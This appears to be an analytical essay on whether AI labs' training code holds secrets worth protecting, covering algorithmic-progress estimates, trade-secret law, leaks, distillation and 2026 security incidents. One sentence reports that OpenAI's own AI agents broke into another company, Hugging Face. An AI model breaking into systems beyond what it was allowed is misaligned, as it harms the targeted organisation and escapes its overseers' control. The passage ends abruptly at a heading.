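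Because of this kind of repeated use, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some stolen methods more valuable, in certain respects, than any single stolen model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training technique that relies on people's preferences. A thief who obtained it before its inventors made it public could have made every language model he trained afterward much more useful, and his advantage would have grown with each generation, even though the theft itself would not have given him a usable model.

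A thief who can't train models could still sell the method to a company that can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop said that even the core idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The RAND report supports the claim that a stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model, but a lab can't cite it as evidence that a particular repository is worth compartmentalizing. The RAND team did not try to estimate the damage from the theft of any specific insight, and it leaves each lab to decide what to protect. The team also calls it "highly contested" whether society gains or loses when general improvements spread.

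### How fast methods have improved

Chinchilla scaling could be an unusually lucky find. To learn the overall contribution of better methods, researchers estimate how quickly the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and some tests of their own, and 231 had enough detail to use. Each had a score for how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. In the formula for the loss, the team added a yearly growth rate to both the number of parameters, N, and the amount of data, D, as if newer models had more of each than they really did. The growth rates that best fit the scores measure the progress in methods.

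"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with an interval of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The estimate leaves out post-training. Growth in computing power improved performance even more than better methods did over the same period.

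The interval doesn't account for every source of uncertainty in the approach. Newer models usually have both better methods and more computation, and the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically. Gundlach and colleagues cite a critique by the researcher Parker Whitfill, who argues that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress about tenfold.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by first placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each containing models of different sizes trained with the same method, to estimate how much capability rises with computation alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms and data, and concluded that the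 computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

The range around that figure runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. It is so wide because the three families, with four models each, give different estimates of the value of computation. The first two give yearly falls of about fivefold and fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

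The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. The paper estimates catch-up progress, which is how fast the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. It draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used their training computation most efficiently. With post-training included, the line implies that the computation needed falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper thought this was an overestimate. One reason for doubt is that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, which raises their scores by more than their real ability.

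Other estimates are close to the historical one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three halving times. The 2024 result from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank is 8 months, Amodei's own guess of about fourfold a year implies 6 months, and a separate study by Gundlach, based on falling prices for the use of open models, gives 7½ months. The three estimates agree less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

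Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says nearly all the evidence points to a several-fold fall each year in the compute needed to reach a given capability, but it warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that much of the progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. Restricting access to code would not protect that part of a lab's lead if the lab stores its data separately.

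Even at the slow end of the 2024 interval, a 1.8-fold fall each year, a lab whose methods are a year ahead of a rival's pays about $220 million less for a run that would cost the rival $500 million. But theft would gain the rival only the part of that lead that it could not have learned from public sources.

### How much of the progress was secret

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the progress between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate, which implies that models became about 22,000 times more efficient over those years.

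In the first experiments, researchers replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of 1.5, and only a handful were close to or above 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times. So a thief who steals five tricks can't count on getting the full product of their separate gains, and a lab that values its secrets one by one will overestimate their total value.

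They then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach the same loss in their smaller runs, and 29 times as much in larger ones. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the trend gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling multiplies this by 3.7, and the changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6, for a total improvement of about 3,360-fold.

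On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement. Google published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published Chinchilla scaling in 2022. Researchers had published the smaller changes too, so the whole improvement was available to anyone who read the papers.

The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of about 6.5, and in this account any secret methods would have to be part of that gap. A multiplier of 6.5 would save over $420 million on a $500 million run, but several other things could explain the gap. Gundlach and colleagues mention better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, many small improvements they didn't test, and errors in their own extrapolation. The extrapolation errors could be large, because their biggest model had 29 million parameters and they projected the results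 to budgets many thousands of times larger than theirs. The original figure of 22,000 may also be too high.

So the historical record is some evidence against the view that secrets drove progress up to 2023, but we can infer much less from it about the labs' position today. Most of the data came from published papers, which would omit any method a lab kept secret. The record also ends around the time that, according to Aschenbrenner, the leading labs stopped publishing. The later estimates, sixfold from the Llama comparison and at least 16-fold from MIRI, could include the effects of undisclosed methods, but we can't separate those from the effects of published ones.

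If the best methods help large runs most, a small trial may not show their value. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers may need a lot of computation to recognize an important improvement, and that some methods might even look harmful in small tests. A lab that has run the large tests knows which of the many ideas in the literature are worth using at frontier scale. Its configuration files record those choices, even if every idea in them is public. This record may be the most valuable thing in a lab's code, and it could remain valuable even if researchers published every technique but not their full results.

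Scale also limits who would gain from a theft. A startup might get almost nothing from a method that saves a frontier lab hundreds of millions of dollars. The m in the savings formula also has to be measured against the method the thief already uses. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient variant. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A secret that makes a lab 3,000 times more efficient than it was in 2012 could be worth nothing to a rival who has made the same improvements.

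The most direct evidence on differences between companies is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It finds that company-specific effects explain 14% to 18% of the differences in performance between language models. Among smaller models, some developers use computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others. At the frontier, however, 80% to 90% of performance comes from the amount of computation.

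This is good evidence that some companies know how to do things that others don't, or at least do them better. But a company effect can also come from better data or more experienced engineers, and a thief wouldn't get either by copying the repository. Methods still matter despite the frontier result, because the same efficiency gain saves more money when a lab spends more on computation. A 61-fold advantage on a $10 million run saves just under $10 million, while a 1.25-fold advantage on a $500 million run saves $100 million.

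### Why trade-secret law rewards restriction

A lab also has a legal reason to restrict its code. To count as a trade secret under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. Its owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner of a trade secret can sue someone who steals it, and the thief may face criminal charges.

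A lab could use the savings formula to argue that a training method passes the first test. An access list helps with the second, because it is evidence that the company treated the code as valuable before anyone stole it. Letting every engineer read the code doesn't automatically forfeit protection, since the law requires only reasonable measures, and passwords and confidentiality agreements also count. But a defendant accused of stealing the code will point out that thousands of colleagues could open the same file.

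The law protects a secret only against improper means. A rival may freely use the same method if he discovers it independently or works it out by studying a product he obtained honestly. If a thief publishes the method, the lab can sue the thief but has little hope of stopping everyone who reads about it. An American court judgment is also unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service, the thief Amodei and Aschenbrenner worry about most.

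The law rewards companies for treating information as secret, so they have a reason to call almost all their code confidential, whether or not it contains anything a rival would want. A confidentiality notice at the top of a file is therefore poor evidence that the file holds a $100 million secret.

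## The case that these secrets spread quickly or cannot be copied from code

A training method is worth $100 million to a rival only if the rival doesn't already have it and could use it. People who doubt that lab code needs much protection argue that rivals soon have the method anyway, that they can't use it with the code alone, or both.

These arguments are in tension, because a method that is useless to anyone who hasn't worked with it shouldn't spread quickly. Both can still be true of methods that spread when engineers change jobs, since the engineers take the idea and the skill with them. If methods spread anyway, an access list only delays this. If the code isn't enough by itself, the list protects something most thieves couldn't use, and a lab might do better to put its effort into keeping its staff.

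### Liang Wenfeng on closed source

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has made both arguments. In a July 2024 interview, translated into English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he discussed multi-head latent attention (MLA), a design that cuts the memory a model needs for earlier text to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. DeepSeek had published MLA two months before, and the interviewer asked whether others would quickly copy it.

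DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that "in the face of disruptive technologies, moats created by closed source are temporary," and that even OpenAI's secrecy couldn't prevent others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's real advantage was its team, whose members accumulate know-how as they work, and said the company lost nothing by publishing papers.

The interviewer later reminded Liang of an earlier remark that technology has no absolute secrets. Liang replied, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." He said Nvidia's chips are easy to replicate in theory, but a competitor would have to build a team from scratch and then catch up with the next generation, so Nvidia keeps a wide lead. MLA also took time to develop, since a team spent months getting it to work after one young researcher thought of it while reviewing how such designs had evolved.

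Another of Liang's answers weakens his case. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much computing power as the best labs abroad because of differences in model design and training, and that their less efficient use of data doubled the requirement again. That fourfold gap equals about 15 months of progress if methods improve threefold a year. Some of it must have come from things that foreign labs knew and hadn't published. Their secrecy may have been temporary, but Chinese companies had to spend more on computing while it lasted.

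Liang also had reasons to prefer openness. DeepSeek was then a follower, and followers gain more from an open field than leaders do. He said that publishing earned the company respect and appealed to talented people.

More recently he may have put more weight on chips. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that comments "widely attributed" to him about US-China competition had gone viral. According to OODA Loop, he told investors in a leaked four-hour talk that access to computing power was the main gap between the two countries. If the remarks are genuine, he no longer thinks methods are the main thing Chinese labs lack.

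### What DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek acted on Liang's view in December 2024, when it released its V3 model with a long technical report. The engineers explained how they trained the model with 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to compute with but less precise, and which calculations they kept at higher precision. They also explained how they scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they computed. This overlap mattered because DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia made with slower communication between chips to comply with US export rules.

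The report even includes settings of the kind a lab keeps in a configuration file, such as the learning rate for each stage of training and the number of text sequences the model processes per step, which rises from 3,072 to 15,360.

DeepSeek also published code from its training and serving systems over five days in February 2025. The release included kernels for MLA, a library that passes data between chips holding different parts of a model, and a file system that feeds data to the chips at high speed. One package multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers, and its central routine is only about 300 lines long. DeepSeek did not release its training data or its complete training framework.

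Competitors used what DeepSeek published. In July 2025 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2, whose architecture is close to V3's and includes MLA, which had been public for 14 months. So a useful method can take over a year to reach a competitor's main model even when it is public, though Moonshot may have had other reasons to wait.

DeepSeek's openness is good evidence that Liang meant what he said, but weaker evidence about how much a leading lab would lose if its secrets got out. DeepSeek trails the leaders, so it risks little by sharing what they may already know.

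### How methods get out

RAND's experts thought people were the weakest point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal an insight, six of which they added to an earlier RAND list for model weights. Five of the six involve people or places more than computers: drawing information out of employees in conversation, hiring or approaching former employees, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Someone glancing at a laptop in a café could copy a learning rate, which is impossible with two terabytes of weights.

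Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on the judgment of 20 experts, who rated the risk from former employees as feasible even for amateurs. The experts also worried that staff would innocently reveal secrets in casual conversation or conference talks. Their judgment doesn't show how often such leaks happen, but it seriously challenges the view that closing a repository will keep a method secret.

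The law does little to stop employees from joining a competitor. Courts in California, where several leading labs have their headquarters, generally refuse to enforce contracts that forbid it. The law bars an engineer from taking trade secrets to a new employer but lets him take his general skill, and it is hard to tell which he is using when he suggests a setting in a meeting.

Some methods come from outside the labs. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest produced Muon, an optimizer that other researchers later found useful for much larger models. Kimi K2 uses a variant of it. Muon is a counterexample to Aschenbrenner's view that outsiders no longer contributed much.

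Independent discovery is harder to establish, because the second discoverer may have had help. The best-known case is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI previewed the first one, o1, in September 2024, but explained little about its training and hid its raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper describing its training. Mark Chen, who helped lead research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

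DeepSeek did have one big hint, since o1 had shown everyone that the approach worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. Their example at the other extreme is a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. Most of what a lab keeps in its configuration files is probably closer to the subtle trick. Outsiders can learn a great deal from a lab's products, but they are least likely to learn the details in its code that way.

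The rival may also have learned from the model's answers through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had seen reports that DeepSeek had distilled an OpenAI model but hadn't looked closely enough at the evidence to judge it. He said distilled models often pick up the mannerisms of the original, and that some companies hide their models' reasoning to make distillation harder.

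Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't always work. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. This could make distilling a rival system cheaper.

Distillation transfers an ability without the method that produced it. A developer who distills mathematical skill from someone else's model still doesn't know how to train a model with that skill from scratch. But the developer may no longer need to, so distillation reduces the value of a secret method even if the method never leaks.

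### How far behind the open models are

One way to measure all of this together is by how long others take to match a leading model. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

Other comparisons give longer lags. Open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities and about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag has also varied over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took over a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual coding tasks. R1 followed o1 by only four months but didn't fully catch up with it.

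These lags measure how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's open model, not how far the open model trails today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open model that scored 51 on another index. It matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model had reached 60.

A short lag weakens the claim that secrecy keeps rivals out. Whatever the closed labs knew in early 2026 didn't stop open developers from reaching the same test scores within months. The lag is much weaker evidence of how long any particular secret lasted, for several reasons.

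An open developer can match a closed lab's score without learning its method. It may have found a different method, distilled the closed model, or tuned its own model to the tests. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and it scored 148 points to GPT-5's 150 in Epoch's figures. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train, though it calls that figure speculative. Even if methods improve sixfold a year, six months of progress would explain only about a 2.4-fold difference. Moonshot may have had excellent methods of its own, but it could have reached much the same score by relying on distillation.

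The lag also combines the effects of missing knowledge and a shortage of chips. If Chinese developers had as many chips as American ones, they might match the closed models sooner without learning any secrets. The count starts when a closed lab releases a model, although the lab may have discovered the methods behind it many months earlier.

### How long the field takes to gain 25%

Another way to estimate the life of a secret is to compare it with the pace of the whole field. If methods become r times more efficient each year, the time in months that the field needs to gain a factor of m is

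t = 12 × ln(m) / ln(r)

The table applies this to a method with a compute multiplier of 1.25, which saves $100 million on a $500 million run. The rates are roughly the historical estimate, the estimate from the Llama models, and the top of MIRI's range for catching up. The last column shows the field's total gain over four months, which is the average lag of open models.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to gain a factor of 1.25 | Gain in four months |
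|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.4 months | 1.4-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.5 months | 1.8-fold |
| 60-fold | 0.65 months | 3.9-fold |

A secret worth a factor of 1.25 still gives a lab an advantage after the rest of the field has improved by the same factor. Suppose one lab has the secret and its rival doesn't, and both adopt everything that the rest of the field discovers. After 2.4 months at the slowest rate, both are 1.25 times as efficient as they were, so the lab with the secret is still 1.25 times as efficient as its rival and still pays $100 million less for the same run.

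The advantage ends when the rival finds the same trick or when something better makes it obsolete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat these as two separate parts of an insight's shelf life, which they think can range from weeks to years. Either part can be shorter or longer than the field's average pace would suggest. OpenAI published its mistaken advice on model size in January 2020 and DeepMind corrected it in March 2022, so a gain of a factor of two to four went unused for over two years. At a threefold yearly rate, the field as a whole gains that much in 8 to 15 months. Reasoning models spread in only four months, although they mattered far more than a factor of 1.25.

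The calculation does give the value of a theft in time. A thief who obtains the trick advances as much as the field does in 2.4 months at the slowest rate, or in about 20 days at the fastest. A single trick is therefore worth less time in a faster-moving field, even though it saves the same amount on a run that starts tomorrow. A thief who wants a lasting advantage has to steal many tricks or steal repeatedly.

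### What a reader of the code still lacks

The British sociologist Harry Collins did the classic study of skills that people can't learn from documents. In the early 1970s he visited laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970, and papers on it were available to anyone. Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he studied had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every successful team had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

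The papers left out details that their authors didn't know were important. For instance, one electrical lead had to be short. Scientists who copied a working laser made the lead short because the original was, and only later understood why it mattered. Someone working from a circuit diagram had no reason to keep it short.

This is often a good description of what happens when one lab reads another's paper, but code has to include every step for a computer to run it. If some setting turns out to be as important as the length of that lead, its value is in the configuration file whether or not the engineers understood its importance. A thief with a complete repository is in a better position than a scientist with Collins's papers, because he has something closer to the laser itself.

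Someone who steals the code doesn't get the systems it runs on, though. In April 2025 DeepSeek explained why it wouldn't publish its whole serving engine, although it had already published many of the parts. The engine depended on DeepSeek's own tools for managing its machines, so outsiders couldn't have used it without major changes. A frontier lab's training code is likely to have the same problem, because it may assume a particular arrangement of chips, a private file system and a dataset stored elsewhere.

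A repository also lacks some of the knowledge needed to fix a training run that goes wrong. If a run becomes unstable after three weeks, experienced engineers may recognize the pattern from earlier failures and know whether to restart it or change a setting. Some of that experience is recorded in old experiments and comments, but much of it is only in their heads. A thief would also have to decide which settings still apply to a larger model or a different chip.

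Anyone who copies the code also needs chips. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, many times the cost of V3's final training run. Amodei told ChinaTalk that whether DeepSeek could keep making models near the frontier depended on how many chips it could get. Liang, who competes with Amodei, takes the same view in the leaked talk.

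### Can an AI agent work from a description?

Zhao and colleagues tested part of this argument with AI agents instead of people. They used a contest in which participants modify a training script so that a small model reaches a fixed accuracy sooner on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Each record comes with its script, so the researchers knew exactly which changes had produced each improvement.

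They set 19 tasks. In each, an agent received the script of one record and had to match the speed of the next. Some agents got no help. Others got a description of the changes in pseudocode (an outline of a program written for human readers), in ordinary prose, in the form of a short research paper, or in some combination of these. The score was the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

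(old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record's time)

If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one was 8 and the agent reached 9, it scored 50%.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best performer with hints, recovered about 40% from pseudocode and at most 46% from all three descriptions together. From prose alone it recovered 16% to 26%, depending on how the researchers organized its attempts. DeepSeek's R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it introduced bugs when it tried to make the complicated changes.

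Small errors also accumulated. In a separate experiment, o3-mini had to build each record on its own previous attempt instead of on the human script. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

In 2025, then, a description of an improvement was far from enough for these agents to reproduce it. A thief who steals a repository, by contrast, has the equivalent of the next record's script, and in this contest he could run it on the same type of machine and get the full speed-up at once. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a spy who overhears a conversation than about one who copies code. If anything, it suggests that code is worth restricting even when the general idea has already leaked. The agents' better results with pseudocode, the hint closest to code, also support this.

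The result is also out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The four models tested came out in early 2025 or soon after. On Epoch's index, o3-mini scores about 142 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158, a difference twice the average gap between open and closed models. Newer agents may also have been trained on the winning scripts, which would make a repeat of the experiment hard to interpret.

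### A rival that already has everything else

The argument that code isn't enough is strongest for thieves outside the AI industry, such as a criminal gang. But Amodei and Aschenbrenner worry about a competing lab, or a government working with one, that already has chips, data and people who train large models for a living. In the same interview, Amodei cited an outside estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips in early 2025. A company like that may be missing only a few lines of code.

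Such a company also needs less tacit knowledge than the scientists Collins studied, who were trying to build their first TEA laser. A rival lab already has a working training system, so its engineers can take one setting from the stolen code, test it there and see whether the error falls.

A lead of a few months can also be worth a lot. If the four-month lead came entirely from better methods, the leader would be about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower with efficiency tripling each year, and 1.8 times with it growing sixfold. The leader would then save between $150 million and $225 million on a run that would cost the follower $500 million. Most of the lead's value may come from sales, though. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas newer open models can do many of the coding tasks that took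 Anthropic's annual revenue rate past $65 billion. A company at that rate takes in about $22 billion in four months. It would lose only part of that if a rival caught up sooner, but even a small part would pay for a lot of security.

Amodei wants a lead for safety reasons. He told ChinaTalk that if the US were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months of that time making sure its systems were safe. A country four months ahead can't do that without falling behind. On this view, the lead should be guarded more carefully because it is short, although its shortness also suggests that guarding it hasn't worked very well so far.

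AI agents could make stolen code more valuable by supplying some of the experience that a thief now lacks. They could explain the undocumented parts of a repository and adapt them to different chips. But a rival could also use the same agents to search for better methods, and they might find the lab's trick without any theft. Restricting access to code will matter more than it does now if agents turn out to be better at adapting code than at discovering methods, but if they are better at discovery, a lab will have less and less time to profit from its secrets.

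## What thefts and leaks at AI companies exposed

Between 2023 and 2026, several AI companies lost control of code or private discussions, or say they did. These cases offer a rough test of whether valuable secret methods are in the code. If they are, thieves who copy repositories should get them, but if they are mostly in conversations and people's heads, thieves can get them without opening a repository.

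### Three researchers in OpenAI's monorepo

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's monorepo. They used flaws in OpenAI's public help forum and its login system to take control of employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of these accounts was connected to the company's code through Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) reports that the researchers reached the repositories less than 72 hours after their first discovery. To prove they had access, they used the employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to the monorepo. The change was number 1,186,742 in the repository's running count, which gives some idea of how much work passes through it. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers' first report and later paid them $6,500.

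Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. They wrote that they had avoided learning anything sensitive, and according to Plumb's *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026), they stopped short of reading the source code. But according to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, they read some files and stopped when they realized they might come across sensitive data. 张 also wrote that OpenAI's review found they had read code changes and information about its private repositories only to a limited extent.

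Accounts also differ on what the repository contained. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that the Journal's sources said it contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". 张 describes these secrets as the key to making the company's models faster and more efficient, and says the weights are stored elsewhere. OpenAI told Reuters that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code or the critical details of its models.

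Both could be partly right. A repository can hold methods that save a great deal of money even if the company keeps its newest training recipe elsewhere. The Journal's sources provide the best public evidence that a frontier lab has kept valuable methods where many employees could read them. But the sources are anonymous, and nobody outside OpenAI has described any of the repository's methods or estimated what one would be worth.

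The researchers, who received $6,500, are the only people known to have gained from the access. The money was a reward for reporting a flaw in OpenAI's systems, not a measure of the code's value. OpenAI pointed out that its reward program explicitly excluded tests of the forum.

OpenAI committed more resources to its response. According to the Reuters report published by NDTV, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. This suggests that OpenAI thought it had a lot to lose, though it was also responding to a July incident in which its own AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face.

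The researchers wrote that until the weakness was fixed, an attacker could have taken over the account of any employee who logged in to the forum. Hacktron's chief technology officer described the team as three ordinary people with subscriptions to AI coding tools, and thought serious attackers were more capable. There is no public evidence that anyone else got in the same way, but a careful intruder would have had no reason to leave a numbered proposal behind.

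### Mistral's code for $25,000

A criminal group called TeamPCP stole code from Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, and tried to sell it. In May 2026 the group hid malware in free software packages that many programmers use. The malware reached a Mistral developer's device, and the group got into one of the company's systems for managing code.

TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 repositories, totaling five gigabytes, for $25,000 or less. The hackers promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to bid, and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought the files within a week. They claimed the code covered training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), testing and the delivery of models to users.

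The names of the repositories suggest a more mixed collection. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* lists some for fine-tuning and running models, but also a dashboard, assistants for finance and law, a customer care project and a repository whose name refers to a tender from the drug company Pfizer. Mistral's spokesperson said the sample the attackers provided dealt with customer accounts, subscriptions and billing. Such code would not help anyone train a better model. Sellers normally choose their best material as a sample, but a seller of secret methods has a reason to withhold them, because a buyer who has seen a method no longer needs to pay for it.

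Mistral confirmed the break-in but said the attackers had reached only non-critical repositories and had not compromised its research and testing environments. If that is accurate, the theft provides little evidence about the value of Mistral's best code, because the thieves never had it. But Mistral itself judged the repositories non-critical, and a rival might have considered an internal repository for fine-tuning important.

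The $25,000 asking price is weak evidence against Amodei's claim, even though it works out at about $56 per repository and is 4,000 times smaller than the $100 million he put on a few lines of code. Stolen training code is hard to sell for what it's worth. A buyer can't check the code before paying, can't trust a thief's promise to sell it only once, and needs a large computing cluster to profit from a training method. The few companies with such clusters would risk prosecution and a lawsuit. The thieves may also have known very little about what they had. Someone in their position might accept $25,000 whether the code was valuable or worthless.

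In September somebody offered Mistral's source code for sale again, on a criminal forum. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that Mistral denied anyone had broken into its systems. Amir (2026) found in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the repository names overlapped with those from May, which fits Mistral's denial. Files that Mistral changed after May would have been much better evidence of a second theft than a list of names.

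Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, as alleged core members of TeamPCP before the second offer. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) dates the arrests to 26 August. The September seller may have been another member of the group, a buyer reselling the files, or someone who had only copied the old list. Nobody has publicly identified a company that used the code.

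The same wave of attacks reached OpenAI. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reports that the malware infected the devices of two OpenAI employees who had access to a limited set of internal repositories. The attackers obtained credentials for some repositories, but nobody was known to have used them in further attacks. OpenAI replaced the affected security certificates, and users of its Mac applications had to install updates. A company can replace stolen credentials so that they no longer work, but it has no similar remedy for a stolen method.

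### Claude Code, a tool that customers already had

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant, and copies soon spread online. The company blamed human error in packaging a release and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked.

Claude Code is a client tool and contains no training code. Its leaked source showed how the tool instructs the model, gives it access to files and commands, and keeps track of a long task. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such scaffolding among algorithmic insights, so a competitor with a similar product may well have learned something useful. But customers already had the program in compressed form and could watch how it behaved. The leak saved competitors the work of reconstructing the source and may have shown them some of Anthropic's plans.

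No competitor is known to have lost or gained customers because of the Claude Code leak, though it would be hard to tell because coding assistants were already adopting one another's features. The leak is weak evidence about a lab's most valuable code, since even the tool's entire source code wouldn't reveal how Anthropic trains the model that makes it useful.

### xAI's departing engineers

In September 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI, alleging that eight former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for xAI's chatbot Grok, when they left for OpenAI. Amodei and Aschenbrenner worry about this kind of loss, in which a company's own staff take code to a direct competitor. The other cases of lost code involve outsiders or accidents.

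OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) summarizes the allegations about the two engineers at the centre of the case. It is one party's argument, but it cites the complaint paragraph by paragraph. xAI alleged that Xuechen Li accepted a job at OpenAI, uploaded xAI's source code to a personal cloud account, and later copied it to his own laptop. Li never started the job. xAI alleged that the second engineer also downloaded source code but deleted it before he started at OpenAI. OpenAI denied receiving or using any of xAI's secrets, and Li has denied wrongdoing.

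Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", she wrote, as quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged a theft, or that xAI's former employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs.

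xAI tried again with a complaint that focused on a presentation Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to the Reuters report by Stempel, in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques, which Li understood, and wanted secrets related to Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025. OpenAI had said that the presentation never took place. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that one couldn't infer from such a request that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential.

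In these rulings, Lin decided only that xAI's allegations, even if true, did not make OpenAI liable. Lin did not decide whether anyone took code, and xAI is suing Li separately over what he allegedly took. The rulings show how hard it is to prove that a competitor gained from a theft. xAI claimed to know which engineer had copied its code, on which day, and to what kind of account, but it couldn't see what happened inside OpenAI.

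In its second complaint, xAI also shifted its argument from files to people, claiming that OpenAI wanted techniques Li could explain in an interview. He could have done that without copying any code. The first complaint had failed, so the shift may reflect the needs of the lawsuit more than the value of the code. In January 2026, an American jury did convict a former Google engineer of stealing confidential AI information for China, but he too had legitimate access, and he took thousands of pages of material.

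### Messages, meetings and a recording device

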